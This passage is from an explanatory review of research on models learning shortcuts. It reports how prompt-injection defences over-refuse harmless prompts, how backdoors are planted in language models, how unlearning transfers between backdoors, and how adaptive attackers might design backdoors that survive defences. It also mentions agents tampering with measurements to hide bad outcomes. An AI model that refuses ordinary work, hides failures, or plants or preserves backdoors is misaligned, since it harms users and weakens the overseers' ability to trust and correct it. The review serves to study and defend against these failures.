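| Concept opinion (beer) | 90.5 / 69.4 | 77.5 / 61.0 | 78.1 / 57.0 | 88.9 / 66.7 |

A2R was almost unaffected by the category cue but did much worse than BERT when the writing style changed. The category cue is a country or city mentioned in a separate sentence, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that A2R can leave that sentence out. Leaving out sentences does not remove the style cue, because every sentence carries it.

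The size of the drop alone can be misleading, as can the accuracy gap for images. On the emotion texts, CR had a smaller drop than BERT for all five cues, but it scored lower than BERT on the reversed pattern for three of them. With the single-term cue, for example, BERT fell by 48 points to 35.3, while CR fell by 31 points to 17.5.

Larger models did not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When the association between "honestly" and high Yelp ratings reversed, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 4 points and the 13-billion-parameter version lost 56. On the emotion texts, all three models lost 31 to 37 points when the authors' styles switched.

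### Rewriting sentences in twelve ways

Alavi tested whether broad coverage works for text. A language model rewrote MultiNLI pairs according to 12 instructions, such as adding or removing negation, changing word overlap, lengthening the hypothesis and changing names or style. A second model checked that the label still applied. Alavi then trained BERT either on all 12 families of rewrites equally or only on rewrites suggested by its mistakes.

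| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS pairs that do not follow | Worst of six HANS groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% | 5.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.7% | 58.3% | 33.8% | 24.4% |
| Selected rewrites | 84.5% | 62.8% | 26.9% | 7.1% |
| All 12 families | 84.5% | 64.7% | 31.7% | 9.5% |
| Product of experts with known overlap features | 83.3% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 38.7% |

Training on all 12 families was at least as good as selecting rewrites, and the two-point difference was not statistically significant over three runs. Selection confirmed mainly differences in style and never proposed word overlap, the important cue. Counting the words in one sentence cannot detect overlap, because overlap is a relationship between two sentences. The language model that compared successful and unsuccessful pairs also missed it.

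Neither approach came close to the defence built with knowledge of the overlap cue. The instructions included changing the overlap, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites in any family had complete overlap without entailment, the pattern that HANS tests. Naming a cue in an instruction therefore does not ensure that the training data will cover it.

Alavi also tested Qwen2.5-7B, the model that wrote the rewrites, without training it on MultiNLI. It scored 82.2% on HANS, well above every BERT model in the table. But this good result did not carry over to a wider suite that also covers negation, the position of information and Bible-style language, where its score on the worst shortcut was 49.4%, below the 53.1% of BERT trained with ERM.

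### Supervised and preference training

Developers often adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers. Preference training also uses bad answers, so the model learns what to avoid. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference methods, DPO and KTO, in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. All three are general training methods rather than defences, but the choice between them could affect which shortcuts a model learns.

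Either 10% or 90% of the training examples contained a planted cue. Some cues were unnecessary features of the good answers, such as a date. Others came from restricting the examples, for instance to arithmetic problems with answers from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy averaged over three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is for 10% and the second for 90%.

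| Task and planted cue | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain words in good answers | 55.1% / 56.7% | 77.5% / 78.1% | 80.2% / 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% / 64.3% | 78.7% / 77.9% | 80.0% / 75.1% |
| Questions about a document, date in good answers | 39.9% / 42.3% | 31.1% / 30.2% | 30.4% / 31.7% |
| Questions about a document, answer late in the text | 43.9% / 32.0% | 30.5% / 30.1% | 30.2% / 29.0% |
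| Questions about a document, every good answer is "no answer" | 46.5% / 10.8% | 30.9% / 28.4% | 30.7% / 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training works better for arithmetic and supervised training works better for questions about documents. The second conclusion depends on the cue. Supervised training started with the highest accuracy on document questions, but lost 36 points when most of the good answers were "no answer", and ended below both preference methods.

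Preference training may also have been stable simply because it changed the model less, and so learned less from the planted cue. Supervised training made three passes through the data, while the preference methods made one, and its learning rate was nearly seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO. The researchers did not report the models' accuracy before training, which would have helped to test this explanation.

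### When a defence learns its own shortcut

Trained defences can also learn shortcuts. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read, such as a web page. Developers can fine-tune the model to resist these instructions or train a separate filter to detect them. Both methods train on example attacks, which tend to share superficial features.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two fine-tuned defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on harmless prompts. Because attacks often come late in a prompt, they first put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. The table shows the results for MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

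| Model and defence | Refusals, first question | Refusals, second question | Accuracy, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

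The defended models usually answered the first question but often refused the second. Position is a somewhat useful cue, since an injected instruction often follows the legitimate one. But a model that relies on it will also refuse the second question when a user asks two.

The second test used 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. These words are like the triggers that attackers plant in language-model backdoors, except that the model learns the association by accident. Llama 3 refused 7.1% of the prompts without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. On Mistral, StruQ raised refusals from 2.7% to 15.0%, while SecAlign lowered them to zero.

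The researchers also tested five separate filters. Four of them refused more of these prompts than any of the fine-tuned models did, as the next table shows.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with attack words | Same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
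| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues state that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure matches LakeraGuard's 49-point rise between the first two columns, which compare different sets of prompts. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts lowered refusals by 0.9 to 30.1 points. The words had an effect, but most of LakeraGuard's rise came from other differences between the two sets.

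The third claim is that defended models do worse on topics missing from the defence's training data. Llama 3 with StruQ had the largest of the four losses, with average accuracy on three exam benchmarks falling from 31.6% to 12.8%. This 18.8-point drop is well below the 40% in the paper's abstract. For the other three defended models, the averages match those from the two-question test, so refusals to answer the second question probably account for much of the loss.

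Accuracy on the first question is a better guide to the effect of topic. On MMLU it fell by between 8 and 16 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the change ranged from a 6-point loss to a 2-point gain. The third benchmark, AIME, adds no information about accuracy because both models scored zero on it even without a defence. Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks as well, but have not tested how this would affect the rejection of real attacks.

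## Can training against known shortcuts protect against unknown ones?

Training against known shortcuts sometimes protects against unknown ones, mainly when the unknown shortcuts resemble the known ones. In Alavi's experiment with eight planted cues, covering four gave no protection against the other four. But in several experiments from 2025 and 2026, vision-language models trained on some misleading cues did better on others, and language models trained to ignore one backdoor trigger also stopped responding to others.

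### 124 misleading cues from one model's errors

SpuriVerse is a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Its builders did not choose the cues in advance. As *Escaping the SpuriVerse* explains, they looked for them in the errors of the vision-language model GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then reviewed these errors and blamed 1,717 of them on a misleading cue. Human annotators agreed in 194 cases.
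3. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without it. If the question is about the weather, for example, both scenes might be sunny, but one includes a person with an umbrella.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description.
5. Three models answered the question for all 20 pictures. The researchers kept a case if at least one model scored 30 points or more lower when the cue was present.

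This left 124 cases. Each contributes its original question and the ten generated pictures with the cue, which makes 1,364 questions in total.

The last step is a weak filter because ten pictures is a small sample. A model with a 50% chance of getting each picture right, with or without the cue, will still show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction 13% of the time. If three such models make independent errors, at least one will show such a gap about a third of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little real effect.

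The largest category (37.1% of the cases) is visual predominance, where a model describes the most eye-catching part of a scene instead of the part in question. Another 33.1% are object co-occurrences, such as ski poles that make a model answer "skiing" when the person is walking. The rest involve context, materials, resemblance or position. Not all of them fit the usual idea of a shortcut. Mistaking a mannequin for a person, for example, may just be a failure of recognition.

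Guessing would get 40.7% of the original 124 questions right. All 15 models tested did worse, from 17.3% for GPT-4o to 35.0% for a small Qwen model. GPT-4o's score is low partly because the questions were chosen from ones it had already got wrong. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored 68% to 85%. The newest models in the comparison, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

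### Fine-tuning on some cues and testing on others

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, on 70% of the cues, validated on another 10%, and tested on the remaining 20%, or about 25 cues. The table gives average accuracy over five random splits. "Unseen cues" are the original questions for the cues held out of training.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
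|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original questions with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on the original questions raised Qwen's score from 35.2% to 45.6%, which is two or three more correct answers out of 25, and the score had a standard deviation of 7 points across splits. The gain from generated pictures is much too large to be noise. There were ten times as many generated pictures as original questions, which may explain part of the difference. Extra training alone does not explain it, because fine-tuning on ordinary questions helped Llama only a little and Qwen not at all.

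*Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene. They could also have learned to reject the obvious answer, since it was wrong in every generated picture they trained on. The chance score of 40.7% would fit 78 two-option questions and 46 four-option ones. If that is the mix, a model that always rejected the obvious answer and guessed among the rest would score 75%, close to the 78% and 80% in the table.

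The models cannot have followed that rule everywhere, or their accuracy on ordinary questions would have fallen much further. But accuracy did fall by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama, which suggests that they applied something like the rule too widely. A better test would include pictures where the cue points to the right answer, such as umbrellas in the rain.

The unseen cues were also fairly similar to the training cues. The researchers split the data by individual cue, not by category, so a model tested on one object co-occurrence had usually trained on dozens of others. Holding out a whole category would be a harder test. But nobody planted these correlations, and the original questions use real pictures, so the results are better evidence about natural shortcuts than most of the experiments with planted cues.

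A warning in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on the original questions. The researchers told models that some features might be misleading and asked them to describe those features before answering. Accuracy on all 124 original questions rose from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama and from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than two points.

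### Learning several rules from the same data

Fine-tuning of this kind needs examples in which the cue is misleading, and there are none if the cue matches the label perfectly in the training data. For such cases, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, propose ACE, a method that trains two classifiers that both fit the labelled data but disagree on some new, unlabelled examples. A person can then use a few labelled examples from the new data to choose between them, and neither step requires anyone to name the shortcut.

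ACE finds the new examples on which the two classifiers already disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on them. The invented figures below show how likely each kind of disagreement is, where a and b are the probabilities that the first and second classifiers give to "waterbird".

| New picture | a | b | First "landbird", second "waterbird": (1 − a) × b | First "waterbird", second "landbird": a × (1 − b) |
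|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 42% | 12% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 18% | 8% |

If the user assumes that the bird and background conflict in at least half of the new pictures, ACE selects two of the four, pictures 2 and 3. On picture 2, it trains the first classifier to answer "landbird" and the second to answer "waterbird". On picture 3, it swaps the two answers. As training continues, one classifier may come to rely on the bird and the other on the background.

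Two earlier methods, DivDis and D-BAT, also train classifiers to disagree, but make stronger assumptions about how often. DivDis works best when the two features are unrelated in the new data, and D-BAT works best when they always conflict. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which the cue matched the label perfectly, varying the share of new examples where the two features conflicted from 10% to 100%. ACE did best when the minimum share it assumed was close to the true share. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it beat the other methods whenever the true share was at least 50%, but did poorly when the true share was lower.

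They also tested the methods on the standard version of Waterbirds, which does contain exceptions. The second column shows how well the other classifier had learned to recognise backgrounds.

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
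| ACE, assumed minimum of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assumed minimum of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE separated the two features well, but its worst-group accuracy was unimpressive. ERM alone did better in the experiments by Roder and Schweighofer and by Idrissi and colleagues, so the ACE experiments had a weak baseline. The ACE experiments also used labelled test data to decide which classifier was which.

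In another test, a language model learned from measurements of whether an outcome was good, such as whether a diamond was still in its vault. The measurements were always right in the labelled data, but in about 10% of the new cases an agent had tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. Training a probe to look for signs of tampering worked best at telling real successes from faked ones. ACE came within one point of it on the diamond task and beat DivDis on both tasks in the test.

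Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the assumed minimum. The loss on held-out data gives some indication of the right value, but their method for interpreting it relied partly on knowing the answer. They also note that two classifiers can disagree about something irrelevant, in which case neither may have learned the intended rule.

The method also becomes harder to use as the number of cues grows. Two classifiers can disagree in two ways, but nine (one for the core feature and one for each of eight cues) can disagree in 510. ACE also needs new, unlabelled examples in which the features conflict, so it could not expose a backdoor if the trigger never appeared in that data.

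### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress others

The most direct evidence of transfer for backdoors comes from Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They gave one language model eight backdoors at once. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, two put it entirely in upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words.

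They planted the backdoors by briefly continuing the model's original training on web text, with 1% of the samples poisoned for each backdoor. To remove one, they taught the model to ignore its trigger by training on fresh text in which 1% of the samples contained that trigger followed by the normal continuation. They then tested the other seven. As a control, they ran the same training without any triggers, and all the backdoors survived.

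In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly intact. Most of the effects ran in both directions, so unlearning the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones. The main exception was the fixed sentences, which still appeared almost every time after the researchers unlearned any other kind of backdoor. The pattern was broadly similar across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about two points of the control's.

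All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a small test in which ten owl emojis triggered the positive tone. Unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The test is limited evidence that unlearning transfers between different kinds of trigger, because it involved one pair of backdoors in one model.

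The developers of the Gaperon models planted French and German backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Unlearning either language backdoor removed the other. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, also weakened both language backdoors. A defender can therefore sometimes weaken someone else's backdoor by planting a new one and removing it.

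*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible reason for the transfer between languages. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the French and German triggers activate some of the same internal features. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the features the paper identified were specific to one language. Shared features alone do not guarantee that removing one backdoor will disable another, because a feature that detects a trigger almost perfectly may have little control over the output.

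### Predicting when the transfer fails

Bouger and colleagues suspected that unlearning transfers when two removals change the model in similar ways. For each component c of the network, they measured the shift d_c, which is how far the component's activation moved during a removal. They measured it on prompts containing the trigger of the backdoor of interest, b. They then compared the shifts from removing another backdoor, b′, with those from removing b itself:

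distance(b′, b) = Σ_c |d_c(b′) − d_c(b)|

Suppose removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. If removing the German one shifts them by 0.28, 0.12 and 0.05, the distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.04. If removing "Bob" shifts them by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, the distance from the French shifts is 0.60, so the French backdoor is more likely to survive the removal of "Bob" than the removal of the German backdoor.

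In the experiments, attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for Gaperon. These figures mostly pool all the backdoors in a model. Averaging the correlations for each backdoor gives only 0.66 for the smallest Llama model and 0.73 for the smallest Qwen model, partly because these models had not learned the letter-case backdoors well.

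The distance is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because a defender can calculate it only after removing backdoor b directly, which requires knowing its trigger. It also measures how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two quite different changes can look identical.

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Two defences from 2026 use this kind of transfer deliberately. In both, the defender plants harmless backdoors with known triggers, tries to make the model treat the attacker's trigger the same way, and then removes all the backdoors together. The defences are Locphylax, from Lin, Yu and colleagues' *Backdoor Collapse*, and MB-Defense, from Kim and Lee's *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*.

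| | Locphylax | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A finished model that may contain a backdoor | Training data that may contain poisoned examples |
| Planted triggers | Two, both with the reply "What can I say" | Four, each with its own string of random words as the reply |
| How the backdoors merge | An added loss term pulls the two triggers' representations together in the last layer | The model learns the attacker's and defender's backdoors during the same training |
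| Removal | Training on correct answers to prompts with the planted triggers | The same, using 128 clean examples and a penalty for the planted replies |

Locphylax relies on an overwriting effect. After the defender plants the new backdoors, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce their response, "What can I say", although the defender never trained on that trigger. Training the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear then restores normal answers to the attacker's trigger too.

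Lin and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker's trigger was a single word, a short phrase or a long passage, and it made the model begin its answer with "Aha". Without a defence, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on average. Locphylax reduced this to 4.4%, compared with 74% for ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and 32% for PDB, which also plants a harmless backdoor but does not remove it. Locphylax was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure, and the attack then succeeded 23.1% of the time.

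MB-Defense was tested against four kinds of trigger: a rare word, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure, and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. The attacks trained the model to respond to these triggers with either rudeness or refusal. With Llama 2 7B, they succeeded 84% to 96% of the time without the defence and at most 3.7% of the time with it. The defence's own planted triggers were all two-letter strings, so its protection transferred to clearly different kinds of trigger. It somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary instructions. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy was 90.4% after training on clean data and between 76.6% and 88.9% with the defence.

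But the result depends heavily on how many triggers the defender plants. The table shows the success rate of attacks meant to make Qwen3 1.7B rude.

| Planted triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| One | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Four | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
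| Six | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

The rare-word attack worked far more often with six planted triggers than it had without any defence. Kim and Lee suggest that the model overgeneralises, learning to respond oddly to anything odd in a prompt. More variety in training therefore does not always give more protection.

The choice of planted reply also mattered. When Kim and Lee replaced the random words with normal sentences, attacks meant to make Llama 2 rude succeeded between 16.5% and 80.3% of the time. They also chose the share of planted examples and the strength of the penalty based on attack success rates, which a defender facing an unknown trigger cannot measure.

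Another test avoids this problem. With the settings fixed, the trigger was a natural phrase, "As my personal assistant". The defence cut the success rate from 83.5% to 0% for rudeness and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusal. This is good evidence that the defence transfers to a new trigger, although the planted behaviours were the same as before.

The explanation that the backdoors merge has mixed support. Each trigger changes the model's representation, and Kim and Lee measured how much of the change from a defender's trigger lies along the main directions of change for the attacker's trigger. The overlap averaged 0.25 for rudeness and 0.37 for refusal, far above the level for random directions. But in the rudeness test with the rare-word trigger, replacing the trigger with a harmless nonsense word gave an overlap of 0.47, slightly more than the 0.43 for the defender's triggers. The evidence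 is stronger for triggers that rewrite the whole prompt, because harmless paraphrases overlapped less.

### Features that several backdoors share

A defender might not need to plant anything if different backdoors already use the same internal features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared a clean copy of Qwen3 8B with backdoored copies on the same prompts and recorded which features changed most.

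They used three backdoors to choose the features. One made the model comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking), one made it print a message about being watched, and one locked it unless the user gave a password. Five features ranked among the ten most changed for at least two of these backdoors. The researchers then suppressed each feature in models with four other backdoors. One made the model refuse requests, one made it give harmful advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country, and two made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. The researchers planted one of the sentiment backdoors by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly.

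The table shows how much suppressing each of three features reduced the attack success rate.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (used to choose features) | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Being watched (used to choose features) | 100% | 97% | 8% |
| Password lock (used to choose features) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| Harmful advice by country | 14% | 81% | 79% |
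| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 22% | 5% | 42% |

For every new backdoor except the last, at least one feature gave a large reduction, but a defender would have to know which one to suppress. Feature 3459 would be the natural choice because it did best on the first three backdoors, yet it had almost no effect on two of the other four and little effect on the other two. The password lock is a special case because its trigger restores normal behaviour instead of disrupting it.

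Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors work through a shared mechanism, but the table supports only the weaker conclusion that different pairs of backdoors share different features. They also report that a classifier based on such features can detect triggered prompts for backdoors it was not trained on. Detecting these prompts may be easier than removing the backdoors. However, finding the features required a clean copy of the model, which someone who downloads a suspicious model may not have.

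### What attack success rate misses

These backdoor results all depend on attack success rate, which can fall even though the model still does not behave normally. Suppose a trigger makes a model reply "I can't answer that" to everything. After a defence, 100 prompts with the trigger produce that exact sentence five times, a differently worded refusal 55 times, a wrong answer ten times and a good answer 30 times. If the score counts only the exact sentence, the attack success rate is 5%. But if a clean model would have answered 75 of the prompts well, the trigger still costs the user 60% of the good answers:

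share of good answers lost = 1 − (good answers with the trigger / good answers from a clean model) = 1 − 30/75

Several of the scores above have this weakness. Bouger and colleagues counted the "Bob" and "Alice" attacks as successful only if the exact sentence appeared, and the upper-case attack only if the whole output was in upper case, so a model that wrote half its answer in capitals would have counted as cured. For one set of attacks, Lin and colleagues counted any harmful request as refused if the reply contained a phrase such as "I cannot". That method would miss a model that refuses and then complies.

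Kim and Lee also measured how often the model followed the instruction correctly when the trigger was present. In Qwen3 1.7B, with two planted triggers, the sentence-structure attack had a success rate of 0%, but the model followed only 58.7% of the instructions, while a model trained on clean data followed 79.8% of ordinary instructions. By the formula above, 26% of the good answers were missing, compared with 14% when the defender planted four triggers. Some of this loss is unrelated to the backdoor, because rewriting a prompt to fit the structure can destroy its meaning. In one of their examples, a rewritten question about a car's speed is no longer a question.

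The same problem affects work on internal features. Suppressing a feature might lower attack success because the feature carries the backdoor, or because the model can no longer produce coherent answers. We can only tell which by checking the quality of the answers.

### Attackers who know about the defence

None of these experiments tested a backdoor designed to survive the specific defence used against it. Lin and colleagues describe one of their tests as adaptive, but its attacker only moved the harmful text later in the reply, after an apparent refusal. Locphylax stopped this attack in both models tested. Ordinary distillation also stopped it in one of them, which suggests that the attack was not especially hard to stop. Seeing no successes in the test's 26 samples is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

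A more capable attacker could target the property that makes transfer possible. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires changes unlike those for common backdoors. Their fixed sentences already came close to this, though they were not designed to evade the defence. An attacker might also train a model to keep the trigger's representation close to that of clean prompts, so that Locphylax would not group it with the planted triggers. Similar evasion defeated Khilar's method of reading triggers from weights.

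Several attackers might also poison the same model. Kim and Lee tested one attacker's trigger at a time and leave open how well their defence would work against several at once. The results with six planted triggers are a reason for caution, because the model became more sensitive to unfamiliar triggers as the number of known ones grew.
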